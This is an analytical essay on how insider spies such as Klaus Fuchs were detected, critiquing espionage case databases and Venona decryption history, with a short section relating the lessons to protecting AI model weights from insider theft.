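# How Convicted Insider Spies Were Detected, and What This Implies for Securing AI Model Weights

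## What it means to detect an insider spy

An insider spy misuses access granted by an organisation to pass on secrets. The spy may be an intelligence officer, a soldier, a contractor's engineer or an ambassador's valet. Two of the best-known American cases are Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Robert Hanssen of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who each sold secrets to Moscow for years before being arrested. Counterintelligence is the work of finding such people and hindering the foreign services that use them. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, drawing on a database that a US Defense Department research centre has kept for 30 years.

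### Spying, leaking and stealing trade secrets

An employee who copies a secret file may be committing any of several offences, depending on who gets the copy. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, defines espionage as the secret delivery of classified information (information a government has formally marked as harmful if it gets out) to a party the spy understands is working against his country. The spy usually delivers it through a handler, a foreign officer trained to keep the spy hidden and the deliveries coming. A leaker makes the information public, usually without pay and through journalists or the internet. Wilder separates both from spilling, which is accidental disclosure.

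Theft of trade secrets concerns information that belongs to a company. Information can be a trade secret without being classified, as long as it draws value from not being generally known and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

American law punishes these acts very differently. Under the U.S. Code's section *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, a person who passes defence information to a foreign state, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help the other country, faces up to life in prison. The death penalty is possible where, for example, the secrets concerned nuclear weapons or war plans. Stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit is a separate crime under the section *Economic espionage*, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. For other trade secret theft,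 the maximum is 10 years, and prosecutors must show that the thief knew the theft would injure the owner and benefit someone else, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains.

The categories overlap. Herbig counts seven convicted leakers and also counts all of them as spies, because prosecutors used the espionage statutes against them. Leak prosecutions still raise questions of free speech and press freedom, which the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* treats as unique to such cases.

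The difference that matters most for detection is whether the victim learns of the loss. When a leak is published, the victim knows about the loss and only has to find out who did it. Even that is hard. Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009 the Department of Justice received 153 referrals about leaks, opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects. Trade-secret thieves often give themselves away by leaving their jobs, but investigators tend to recognise the theft late and then have to reach the airport before the employee boards a plane. A spy who stays in his job and copies documents for a foreign service gives no such signal, because the originals are still in the safe and the service wants the theft to stay secret.

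### What a spy has to do, and the traces it leaves

A spy has to get hold of the secret, keep it somewhere and hand it over.

Spies once took information by carrying out paper documents or photographing them. In Herbig's data, original documents and photographs make up half of the media mentioned in accounts of spies who began between 1947 and 1979, but 30 per cent for those who began after 1990. Electronic files rose from 3 to 28 per cent. These percentages count mentions in published accounts, which have many gaps, so they show little more than the direction of change. Of the 27 people in the data who are known to have used information technology for spying since 2000, 20 copied material from computers or networks. Such copying can leave an entry in an audit log, a computer record of who opened, searched, copied or printed what, and when. Spies who rely on memory leave no record of copying,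 and memory accounts for about one in seven mentions for those who began after 1990.

Stolen material that a spy stores is evidence that a search can find. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer convicted of economic espionage for China, took some 300,000 pages home from work over two decades. Ariel Weinmann, a US Navy submariner, downloaded missile manuals to a stolen laptop, gave a printout of one to the Russian embassy in Vienna, and later smashed the hard drive to remove the traces.

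Handing over information involves other people. Meeting the recipient in person has been the most common method in every period that Herbig covers, at 57 per cent of mentions since 1990, and handovers have most often taken place outside the United States. A handover can therefore be traced through trips, absences and sometimes cash. However, 68 per cent of the spies who began after 1990 received no payment, so investigators often have no payments to trace. Electronic contact also leaves a trail. When the FBI investigated Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who leaked to a Fox News reporter working in the same building, it combined both men's entry-badge records with Kim's desk-phone records, his office computer files and the emails between them. This produced a timeline of contacts, meetings and shared files that led to his conviction.

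A trace leads to detection only if somebody notices it and reports it. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes the case of Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant in West Germany who sold NATO war plans to Hungary. Acquaintances saw his new furniture and gold coins. He also approached at least four Army colleagues about an illegal way to make money, and none of them reported him.

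### First lead, identification, proof

A spy case must pass through three stages to end in a conviction. The first lead is the earliest information that a spy may exist, before anyone knows who it is. Identification is when investigators name a particular person. Proof is evidence that a prosecutor can present in court.

The first lead often comes from a defector or a source in place. A defector is an officer of a foreign intelligence service who changes sides and brings information with him. A source in place gives information about that service while still working in it or keeping access to it. Either may know that a spy exists and what he delivered without knowing his name. The spy's own agency then has to begin a mole hunt, an internal search for an unidentified spy.

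Many spy hunts find signs of a leak but never identify the spy. In early 1944 the British suspected a serious leak from their embassy in Turkey. An inquiry found that papers at the ambassador's residence had been left where an enemy agent could have reached them, but it could not identify the agent. He was the ambassador's valet, Elyesa Bazna, who had been photographing documents for the Germans since October 1943. The ambassador thought Bazna too stupid to be a spy, and nobody ever tried him for spying.

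In other cases, investigators identify a suspect but lack evidence they can use in court. An intercepted message or a source inside a foreign service may convince them completely, yet they cannot discuss it in open court. Herbig gives this as one reason prosecutors accept plea bargains to lesser charges, along with wanting the spy's cooperation and lacking the evidence some espionage statutes require. Of the 186 people she classes as traditional spies, 25 were charged with offenses such as making false statements or stealing government property, rather than under the main espionage statutes or their military equivalents.

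The three stages need not share a source. Take an invented case, in which someone in a defence ministry has sold the plans of a radar:

| Stage | What investigators learn | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First lead | A person in the ministry handed over the plans at two meetings in Vienna | A defector, who never knew the name |
| Identification | Forty people opened the plans; one of them was in Vienna on both dates | Audit log and travel records |
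| Proof | Copies of the plans and a list of meeting places are in her flat | A search with a warrant |

A historian of the defector's service would credit the defector with catching her, the ministry's computer staff would credit the log, and the jury would credit the search of her flat. All of them are right, because each step was necessary. The defector prompted the investigation, the log let investigators narrow a list of forty names, and the search made a trial possible.

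Real cases are less tidy, but they have the same structure. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, sent a jihadist website in London the plan of his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf. The authorities learned that someone had disclosed the plan when a raid on the website founder's house found it on a floppy disk. Abujihaad's emails to the website linked him to its staff. More than two years after the founder's arrest, a former roommate, himself under arrest over a planned attack on a shopping mall, told investigators that Abujihaad had blurted out "I think this is about me!" at the news from London. In Chung's case, the FBI got the first lead and the identification together, when it secretly searched the home of his handler, Chi Mak, and found Chung's name in an address book. Weinmann's case began with Weinmann himself, when a customs officer at Dallas–Fort Worth airport noticed his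 name on a warrant for deserters. The espionage investigation then took months.

Any count of how spies are detected therefore depends on which stage of detection it records. *Be Aware*, an undated guide on the website Military.com, lists the four main routes as American sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. It credits information from defectors and other sources in foreign intelligence services with about half of the arrests of Americans who held clearances. That may well be a fair estimate of where first leads come from, but it doesn't show how many of those leads named the spy, or how many would have led nowhere without bank records, logs or a search.

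### Checks on people who are not under suspicion

Organisations also look for spies without any lead, by checking everybody. The oldest check is done before a person gets access. In the United States, officials conduct a background investigation, examining the person's history to decide whether to grant a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The person must also sign a legally binding promise not to disclose classified information, and must have a need to know the particular information. Officials then reinvestigate cleared people periodically. Continuous vetting, which means automated checks of a cleared person's records, now fills the gaps between reinvestigations or replaces them.

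Some agencies also use the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. An examiner then infers deception from the recordings. Judging this or any other check on a whole workforce requires considering the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are spies, and false positives, which are innocent people the test marks as suspect. When spies are very rare, even a fairly accurate test will flag many more innocent people than spies.

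The same tool can do both jobs, but its value may be quite different in each. An audit log that raises an alarm at unusual downloads screens thousands of people, nearly all of them honest. When a defector has already described a particular document, investigators can use the same log to answer a narrow question about a few dozen people. A tool's success in that kind of investigation is poor evidence that it works for screening.

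### Why guardians of AI models read spy cases

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting them from the full range of attackers could require heavy investment, beginning at once. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas how useful stolen know-how is depends on the recipient's engineers and computers. Experts they consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, although they were asked about know-how, not weights. Their framework calls for insider-threat programmes at its middle level of security and includes government-standard vetting among the measures for the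 top two. AI companies may therefore end up adopting methods that governments have used on spies for decades, which is one reason to study how well those methods have worked. Camp gives another reason from the nuclear field, where there were few public cases of insiders at plants to study, so she proposed using counterintelligence history as a stand-in. Spy cases are an imperfect guide to weight theft because many spies deliver repeatedly, and each delivery is another chance to catch them, while a weight file has to get out only once. On the other hand, nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so the thief has to move a file.

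### The evidence, and why most of it is American

Case databases and comparative studies, including Herbig's, supply counts. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) examines why some Americans betrayed their country and how they were caught. Decrypted messages show what a foreign service wrote about its agents, and they were not written as evidence for a trial. Official inquiries examine single cases in detail and have access to secret files, though governments tend to order them after something has gone badly wrong. Court records contain sworn detail, but only for cases that prosecutors chose to bring. Some describe false-flag stings, in which investigators pose as the foreign service that the suspect wants to help. The results of clearance programmes and polygraph experiments provide evidence about screening. Archives that opened after a regime fell can name spies who were never caught,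 so they offer some check on survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from visible cases when the unseen ones differ.

Most of this material is American, partly because the United States is a large target. Major and Oleson (2017), in *Espionage Against America*, put the number of foreign intelligence services working against it at more than 140. The other reason is that the centre behind Herbig's database publishes unclassified reports for security education. Even so, Herbig describes the open sources as often deliberately vague about counterintelligence, and she cautions that a spy may have used a method that no published account of the case mentions.

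## What databases of espionage cases show

To learn how investigators usually catch spies, researchers have to code many cases in the same way. The longest-running American attempt to do this comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), the source of Herbig's figures. The Defense Department founded it in 1986, the year after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years.

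### How PERSEREC built its list

The first report in the series, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people selected from more than 150 candidates. The total rose to 150 in the 2002 report, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017.

The first report covered three groups: people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage; people who killed themselves before trial or sentencing; and people who were not prosecuted despite clear evidence, for instance because they had fled, died or received immunity. Wood and Wiskoff excluded people convicted of mishandling classified papers if nothing showed that they intended to pass them on. Later reports added a fourth group, people who had plea-bargained to a lesser charge. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) added a fifth, people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power who had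 also collected information for it. Prosecutors had begun to prefer that charge because it requires less proof of what the accused knew and intended.

Not all of the 209 people on the list were convicted, although one sentence in Herbig's 2017 report describes them as convicted spies. The list includes Edward Howard, a former CIA officer who escaped abroad before he could be tried.

The growing total is also a poor measure of how much spying went on, because some of the 36 people added between 2008 and 2017 had started decades earlier. The mix of offences changed too. Of those who began before 1980, 94 per cent committed classic espionage, which means passing protected national security information to a foreign government, compared with 78 per cent of those who began after 1989. The others who began after 1989 include leakers and people who broke export controls.

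The researchers worked mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and other people's collections of cases. They checked classified investigative files for missing facts but used almost only information they could publish. Over the years, several coders entered the data using a detailed codebook. For most of the 56 variables in the first report, Wood and Wiskoff had data on at least 110 of the 117 people. The dates are less precise. In 2008, Herbig had only a starting year for 64 of 173 people, which makes it harder to measure how long they spied.

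### Are long spying careers becoming rarer?

Herbig sorts people by when they started spying, not by when they were arrested. Her 2017 figures for how long they lasted are these, with one column added at the right:

| Began | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Under a year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more | 5 years or more, among those who passed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
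| 1947–79 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |
| 1980–89 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |

Herbig calls the fall from 37 to 26 to 18 per cent "a heartening finding for counterespionage" and describes the trend as consistently downward. I don't think the figures support that.

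The first drop in the share of spies who lasted five years or more, from 37 to 26 per cent, occurred because many more people in the 1980s were intercepted at their first attempt. Among people who did pass information, the share was about the same in both periods, at 40 and 42 per cent. Counterintelligence may have become better at stopping beginners in the 1980s, or more people may have tried to spy.

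The second drop, from 42 to 25 per cent, remains after this correction, but it is affected by right-censoring, which occurs when a study ends before some of the events it measures have happened. (Statisticians call the problem truncation when, as here, the unfinished cases are missing altogether.) Someone who began spying in 2012 and is still doing so is not in the table and will be added, as a long career, only once exposed, whereas short careers from the same years are already included.

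The 2008 and 2017 editions show this happening. By 2017 the two older groups had grown by six people, from 66 to 68 and from 70 to 74, and all six net additions had lasted five years or more. The newcomers include Ben-Ami Kadish, who began passing information to Israel in 1979 and was arrested in 2008, and Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a couple who worked for Cuba from 1980 until their arrest in 2009. Herbig warned in 2008 that the proportions for the most recent group might change as more offenders came to light, but the older groups were also still changing, two or three decades after their members had begun spying.

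The second drop would disappear if investigators eventually found just 12 more people who began after 1989, passed information and lasted at least five years. The share would then rise from 12 of 48 (25 per cent) to 24 of 60 (40 per cent). Nobody knows whether 12 such people exist. Some of the drop may also be real, or may reflect the kinds of people on the list. For example, leakers seldom last long, because their work becomes public when a newspaper prints it.

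### Length of spying and delay until exposure

How long a person spied is a different quantity from how long it took to expose him. A spy may stop because he loses his access or his nerve, and live undisturbed for years. Setting the end dates in Taylor and Snow's list beside the start and arrest dates in Herbig's shows how far the two can diverge:

| Spy | Began | Stopped | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
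| David Barnett, CIA | October 1976 | February 1977 | March 1980 |
| Joseph Helmich, Army | 1963 | July 1964 | July 1981 |
| Robert Lipka, National Security Agency | September 1965 | 1974 | February 1996 |
| Jeffrey Gregory, Army | March 1984 | October 1986 | April 1993 |
| John Walker, Navy | January 1968 | May 1985 | May 1985 |

Helmich was arrested 17 years after his last deliveries. Because he spied only for a short time, a table of how long each spy was active makes his case look like a fairly quick success for counterintelligence. An alarm on document copying would have been no use during those 17 years, because he had stopped copying documents. Walker was still spying when the FBI caught him, so the time he spent spying is the same as the time it took to catch him.

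On Herbig's list, 29 of the 68 people who began spying before 1980 (43 per cent) were arrested at least five years after they started, as were 25 of the 74 who began in the 1980s (34 per cent) and 12 of the 67 who began later (18 per cent). One more man in the last group may qualify, but his start date is too vague to tell.

Most of the apparent improvement in the last group is among people who began in 2000 or later, who had the least time to be caught late. Of the 28 people who began in the 1990s, eight (29 per cent) went at least five years before arrest, which is not far below the figure for the 1980s. Of the 39 who began in 2000 or later, only four did. Six of those 39 began in 2011 or after and could not have reached five years before the data ended.

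Even the arrest can come long after investigators identify a spy. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who worked for North Korea, is one of the eight from the 1990s. The FBI had been investigating him for seven years when it arrested him in 2003, so his long delay was a period of surveillance. The lists don't record when investigators first learned of each spy, which would be the best date for measuring detection.

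### Did a wiretap law catch more beginners?

Taylor and Snow used only public information to build a database of 139 Americans officially charged with spying. They excluded those who defected and were never caught. Of the remaining spies, 23 per cent of those detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught at their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent of those detected from 1978 onwards.

Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Before the act, presidents and attorneys general authorised national security wiretaps without warrants. Courts often threw out the resulting evidence, and the FBI grew reluctant to use it. Seeking a warrant from an ordinary court was also unattractive, because an open hearing could confirm to a foreign government that the secrets it had bought were genuine. The act set up a special court that could approve surveillance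 in closed hearings, under rules that trial judges later accepted. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 warrantless national security surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved an average of 530 a year between 1980 and 1994.

The mechanism is plausible, particularly for people who volunteered to spy by phoning a Soviet embassy whose lines the FBI was tapping. But the number of orders is weak evidence for it. The court's orders covered foreign powers and their agents in general, so the total does not show how many helped catch an American spy.

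Wood and Wiskoff had already raised a rival explanation, that more people were trying to spy in the 1980s and were bad at it. They thought this and better counterintelligence equally likely. The people intercepted at the first attempt were typically young, unmarried, junior in rank and motivated by money, and most had volunteered. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, published by the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency then responsible for industrial security, shows a similar pattern. It counts 148 offenders up to 1998. Interception ended the spying of 37 per cent of the military offenders and about 16 per cent of the civilians. Almost 40 per cent of volunteers were caught in the act, compared with 7 per cent of those recruited by someone else.

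Prosecution policy also changed from 1977, when the Carter administration began taking spies to court more aggressively, as both pairs of researchers acknowledge. A clumsy sailor whom the Navy would once have quietly discharged might now be tried and so be included in a database. That would raise the recorded share of failed first attempts even if the FBI caught the same people as before.

A rough comparison of Herbig's three groups suggests that young volunteers probably account for much of the peak in interceptions in the 1980s. People under 30 made up 38 per cent of those who began spying before 1980, 55 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and only 16 per cent of those who began later. The share intercepted fell from 39 per cent in the 1980s group to 28 per cent in the last group, even though the wiretap law remained in force. But young volunteers can't explain the whole pattern,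 because the post-1989 group was much older than the pre-1980 group and its members were still three times as likely to be intercepted. Wiretaps may explain some of that difference, as may the wider use of undercover operations and the broader range of offences on the list.

### Errors in the dates

Taylor and Snow's article also gives inconsistent dates for when Aldrich Ames began spying. The main text gives 1991, but one appendix estimates 1984, and another reproduces a statement of his Soviet earnings dated May 1989. Herbig puts the start in April 1985. The error in the main text matters because the article uses Ames to argue that treason was still possible after the Cold War. He started well before it ended, although he continued afterwards.

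Other disagreements move people from one duration category to another. Taylor and Snow list Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, as active for nine years from 1976. Herbig has him starting in June 1984, some 17 months before his arrest. Steven Lalas, a State Department employee who passed information to Greece, spied for two years according to Taylor and Snow but about 16 according to Herbig. Herbig's list also has errors, including an impossible arrest date for a sailor, Donald King. In a group with only 12 or 19 long careers, a few such errors can noticeably change a percentage.

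### European convictions

Europe had no comparable count until researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) began compiling one. FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) reports that Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson examined 62 publicly known people involved in infiltration or insider espionage, 42 of whom were convicted between 2010 and 2021. Jonsson writes in *Espionage by Europeans* (2024), a journal article based on the convictions, that little is known about who is recruited, why they spy or how they are caught. Earlier research mostly studied single cases, usually British or American.

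Estonia alone accounted for half of the convictions, and the three Baltic states together for nearly two-thirds, as The Geopost reports. The FOI researchers attributed this to those governments' wish to show that the threat was real and that they could catch and convict spies, rather than to any special interest in the Baltic states among foreign services. A country with no convictions may have no spies, or it may prefer to expel a diplomat and say nothing, and the number of convictions does not show which.

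A second FOI study, published in 2026, covers 70 people convicted in 20 EU countries between 2008 and 2024. Russia recruited two-thirds of them, with China second and Iran third, according to BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026). The increase from 42 to 70 can't be used as a growth rate because the second study covers five more years and a different set of countries.

Many of the people in this newer study may not have been insiders. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that their most common method was photography, of subjects ranging from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. Photographing a passing convoy requires no inside access, so clearance checks would not have covered someone who did it, and an employer's computers would not have recorded it.

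The European material on detection is mainly expert opinion. In Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, the researcher Røseth says that exposing spies takes targeted work, such as uncovering communications between Russian handlers and people living in Europe and following up suspicious cases. He also wants the public to be more alert. His description is reasonable, but it does not show how often each method succeeds.

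### Where the "about half" figure comes from

One statistic is presented as a measure of how spies are exposed. *Be Aware* quotes a statement that information from sources inside the foreign intelligence service led to about half of the arrests of Americans with clearances. *Treason 101*, an undated government text for security training, contains almost the same sentence. Neither text gives a number of cases, a period or a reference.

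The neighbouring figures in *Treason 101* can be traced to Fischer's table of 148 cases, but the text changes what they describe. It states that, of cleared Americans arrested in the past 20 years, 26 per cent were arrested before doing any damage and 47 per cent were caught in their first year. Both percentages match Fischer's table, which covers offenders since 1945, with or without clearances. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a companion training text, cites the same database and also applies the percentages to the past 20 years. Heuer adds that counterintelligence operations caught the 26 per cent, which Fischer's table does not record. Some would-be spies expose themselves, including one who described his plans to an off-duty policeman in a bar.

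The two percentages also overlap. Fischer counts 39 people intercepted at the first attempt, or 26 per cent of the 148, and another 30 who lasted less than a year. The 47 per cent figure includes both groups, 69 people in all. A reader of *Treason 101* could easily add 26 to 47 and wrongly conclude that nearly three-quarters of spies fail within a year.

There is no such table for the "about half" claim. Fischer's database has more than 100 variables, but his published tables cover age, motive, payment, length of spying and foreign relatives. The claim may rest on a careful count from classified files or on an experienced officer's impression. Either would deserve some weight, since people inside the system know of sources that never reach the newspapers, but neither can be checked.

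The claim that sources inside foreign services exposed half the spies also implies a higher share among spies who passed information, because a source can seldom report someone who never reached the foreign service. If sources had exposed half of Fischer's 148 offenders, that would be 74 people, nearly all of them among the 109 who passed information, or about two in three of that group. That share may be right for spies who delivered secrets during the Cold War, but it would be a mistake to apply it to would-be spies, most of whom were stopped some other way.

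A better count would need to record the first lead and the identification separately. Something close to a record of first leads has existed since 1988, when a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst named Jepson charted 54 cases and included how each spy was discovered. Wood and Wiskoff drew on that study for their own database, but their summary of its findings covers motives, ages, schooling and marriages and leaves out discovery. Herbig also recorded how people were caught when she could find out, but her 2008 and 2017 reports don't tabulate the results.

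## Decrypted messages: Venona and Klaus Fuchs

There is a detailed record of the first lead for one group of spies, those who worked for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. American codebreakers read some of the telegrams in which Soviet intelligence officers reported on these spies to Moscow. The programme, later code-named Venona, began in February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, and ran until 1980. It produced about 3,000 translations, according to *Venona Story* (2019), a history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which inherited the work. Most of the important telegrams came from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, which went by other names at the time.

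The best-known spy they exposed was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb for Britain and the United States.

### The one-time pad and the mistake that broke it

A Soviet code clerk encrypted each message in two steps. First he replaced words and phrases with four-digit numbers from a codebook. Then he added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet whose only other copy was supposed to be in Moscow. He added without carrying, so 7 + 8 gave 5. The clerk in Moscow subtracted the same digits and looked up the result in the codebook.

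If nobody uses the page again, no amount of skill or computing power can break the message. Suppose an eavesdropper picks up the number 5562. The clerk's code number could have been 2715, with 3857 as the pad digits (the key), or 9041, with 6521 as the key. Because the pad digits are random, both keys are equally likely, and so is the key for every other possible code number. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about which word the clerk wrote.

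For a few months in early 1942, the KGB centre that made the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, says in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) that the reason is unknown, but notes that the Soviet regime was under great strain at the time. Clerks in different offices then unknowingly used copies of the same page. A KGB officer's report might be encrypted with the same key as a Soviet trade mission's telegram about American war supplies.

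Here is an invented example with one code number from each telegram:

| | Code number | Key | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade telegram | 2715 ("shipment") | 3857 | 5562 |
| KGB telegram | 6092 ("scientist") | 3857 | 9849 |

The codebreaker sees only the last column. She subtracts 5562 from 9849, digit by digit without borrowing, and gets 4387. That is also the difference between the two code numbers, because both telegrams use the same key, which cancels out. She knows neither number, but if she guesses one correctly, she can work out the other. Trade telegrams are full of routine phrases, so she tries "shipment", which she knows is 2715, adds 4387 without carrying, and gets 6092.

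One such guess can't be confirmed on its own, because any guess would produce some number. Codebreakers test guesses over a longer stretch of text, where correct ones keep producing numbers that also appear in other KGB telegrams.

She must then find out what 6092 means. Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, reconstructed the KGB codebook by analysis, without seeing a copy. In late 1946 he solved the part used for spelling out English words, which made names readable. On 20 December he found a list of leading atomic scientists in a two-year-old telegram.

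### How much the codebreakers could read

The codebreakers' success depended on how many duplicate pages an office had happened to use. They could read 49 per cent of the KGB telegrams sent from New York to Moscow in 1944, 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942, but only 1.5 per cent of those sent from Washington in 1945. Many of the telegrams they could read still had gaps. They could recover a passage only if the Soviets had used the page twice, and even then, as Hatch (2022) points out in *Venona*, recovery was not certain.

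The telegrams also referred to agents by cover names. Gardner passed his translations to Robert Lamphere of the FBI. FBI agents compared them with files, interviews and surveillance reports, then reported back to Gardner. Their findings sometimes helped him read more of the text. By June 1950, Lamphere had a list of 64 cover names with a firm or tentative identification and 206 without one.

### From REST to Klaus Fuchs

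The telegrams referred to one source on the atomic bomb by the codename REST until October 1944 and CHARLES after that. *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) describes how the details in the telegrams pointed to Fuchs. Few scientists knew as much about the bomb as this source did. An obvious candidate was Rudolf Peierls, the senior British theorist at Los Alamos, whose wife was Russian. Fuchs was his close friend and colleague.

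| Clue in the telegrams | What other records showed |
|---|---|
| REST had supplied a report numbered MSN-12 | British scientists in New York wrote the MSN reports, and Fuchs wrote number 12 |
| CHARLES had not left for Britain but was at "Camp 2", meaning Los Alamos | Fuchs and Peierls both worked there |
| CHARLES had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister | Fuchs, who had a sister in the United States, had visited a Chicago laboratory on official business in late 1944, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos |

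No single clue was enough to identify Fuchs. A colleague could have handed over a report that Fuchs had written, and several British scientists had moved to Los Alamos. But few people could fit all three, and the Chicago trip ruled out Peierls.

Benson (1995), a formerly top-secret history of Venona written with Phillips's help, dates the FBI's identification of Fuchs to 25 August 1949. The identification rested on telegrams sent between 15 June and 14 November 1944, which the codebreakers had mostly broken in 1948 and 1949. The Chicago telegram is dated 16 November, so it may have confirmed the identification rather than produced it. The FBI identified Fuchs about five years after the telegrams were sent, in the same month that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

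### What the earlier checks had missed

The National Archives in London record that Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany in the early 1930s and fled to Britain in 1933. Britain nevertheless gave him a security clearance in 1941. The scientist who wanted to employ him had told officials that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what the work was for, and that there was "no half-way house", according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*.

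That check could have revealed his politics, but perhaps not any spying, because he may well have been cleared before he had passed on anything. A Soviet document quoted on the same website dates his recruitment to August 1941, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942 as the year he volunteered.

There was more for later checks to find. When Fuchs went to America with the British team in 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's clearance. Before another visit in 1947, a British official asked the US Atomic Energy Commission on 22 October for a new clearance, and the commission granted it on 7 November. The FBI found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name.

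British security officials had already decided in January 1947 to investigate both Fuchs and Peierls and to open their mail. One of their stated grounds was that both were "Germans of the refugee type", which described a whole category of wartime scientists. Fuchs nevertheless stayed in touch with Soviet handlers until 1949, while heading theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. The telegrams exposed him where these checks had failed because they described one man's actions.

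### The confession

After the identification, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, opened Fuchs's mail again, tapped his telephone and investigated him at Harwell. None of this produced evidence of espionage, according to The National Archives. He had ended his contacts with the Soviets that year, so there may have been nothing left to observe.

MI5 therefore needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, confronted Fuchs with details of his Soviet contacts. Fuchs confessed over a series of interviews, and his conviction rested entirely on that confession. Police arrested him in February 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog.

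Fuchs's confession also led the FBI to his American courier, Harry Gold, who was arrested in May 1950. Gold's information, together with more work on the telegrams, led to David Greenglass, a soldier who had worked at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed in June and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

Because Peierls resembled the spy, MI5 tapped his telephone too, and when he landed in Scotland in October 1949, police noted his shabby trench coat and crepe-soled shoes. British officials eventually concluded that there was no substantial doubt about his loyalty and closed his file in 1953. In 1957, the American authorities still refused to let him see their secrets.

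### Why Theodore Hall never stood trial

The telegrams were more explicit about Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, than about Fuchs. Soviet officers used Hall's real name in a telegram dated 12 November 1944. They described him as 19, a furrier's son and a Harvard graduate, and said he had handed over a report on the laboratory and named key people in the project. The FBI matched the cover name used in later telegrams to him.

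FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because prosecuting him would have required revealing the codebreaking. Hall later worked at Cambridge University and died in 1999.

| | Klaus Fuchs | Theodore Hall |
|---|---|---|
| In the telegrams | Cover names and personal details | Real name, age and background |
| When questioned | Confessed | No confession that prosecutors could use |
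| Outcome | 14 years in prison | Never charged |

Identification was easier in Hall's case, yet only Fuchs went to prison.

The telegrams stayed out of court for several reasons. Presenting them would have revealed that the Americans were reading Soviet communications, and might have warned agents who were still unidentified. Dombey adds that such evidence was inadmissible in English and American courts. Even without those obstacles, a jury would have had to trust a translator's reconstruction of an incomplete text in which the accused usually appeared under a cover name.

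Investigators therefore looked for separate evidence. They identified the cover name SIMA as Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, partly because a telegram mentioned her move from New York to Washington. The FBI routed bait documents through her office and arrested her in March 1949, when she was with a Soviet official and had papers in her purse. At her trial, Lamphere could attribute the original suspicion only to a confidential informant. Two juries convicted her, but appeal courts overturned both verdicts. Julius Rosenberg's prosecutors had Greenglass as a witness, but Taylor and Snow note that they too did without the most damaging evidence against him.

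### How reliable the telegrams are

Soviet officers wrote the telegrams to their own superiors as events happened and expected nobody else to read them, so they had no reason to frame anyone. The telegrams also confirmed much of what Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, had told the FBI in 1945. She had named dozens of people but had no documents, and many people dismissed her account.

Even so, an officer might exaggerate his success or list a talkative acquaintance as a source. Benson warns that being named in the messages does not prove for certain that someone secretly worked for Moscow, and that some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody doubted. Analysts also made mistakes. A footnote to one translation identified BUMBLE-BEE as Greenglass, but a handwritten correction changed the name to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist.

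A more serious mistake concerned a source codenamed FOGEL and later PERS, who had supplied plans of an atomic plant. In 1999 a British magazine article identified the source as Peierls, who was by then dead, based on a few lines of incomplete decrypted text. Dombey, a friend of the family, argued that the dates and places didn't fit. Notes made from KGB files later cleared Peierls by showing that PERS was Russell McNutt, an American engineer who had worked on the design of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

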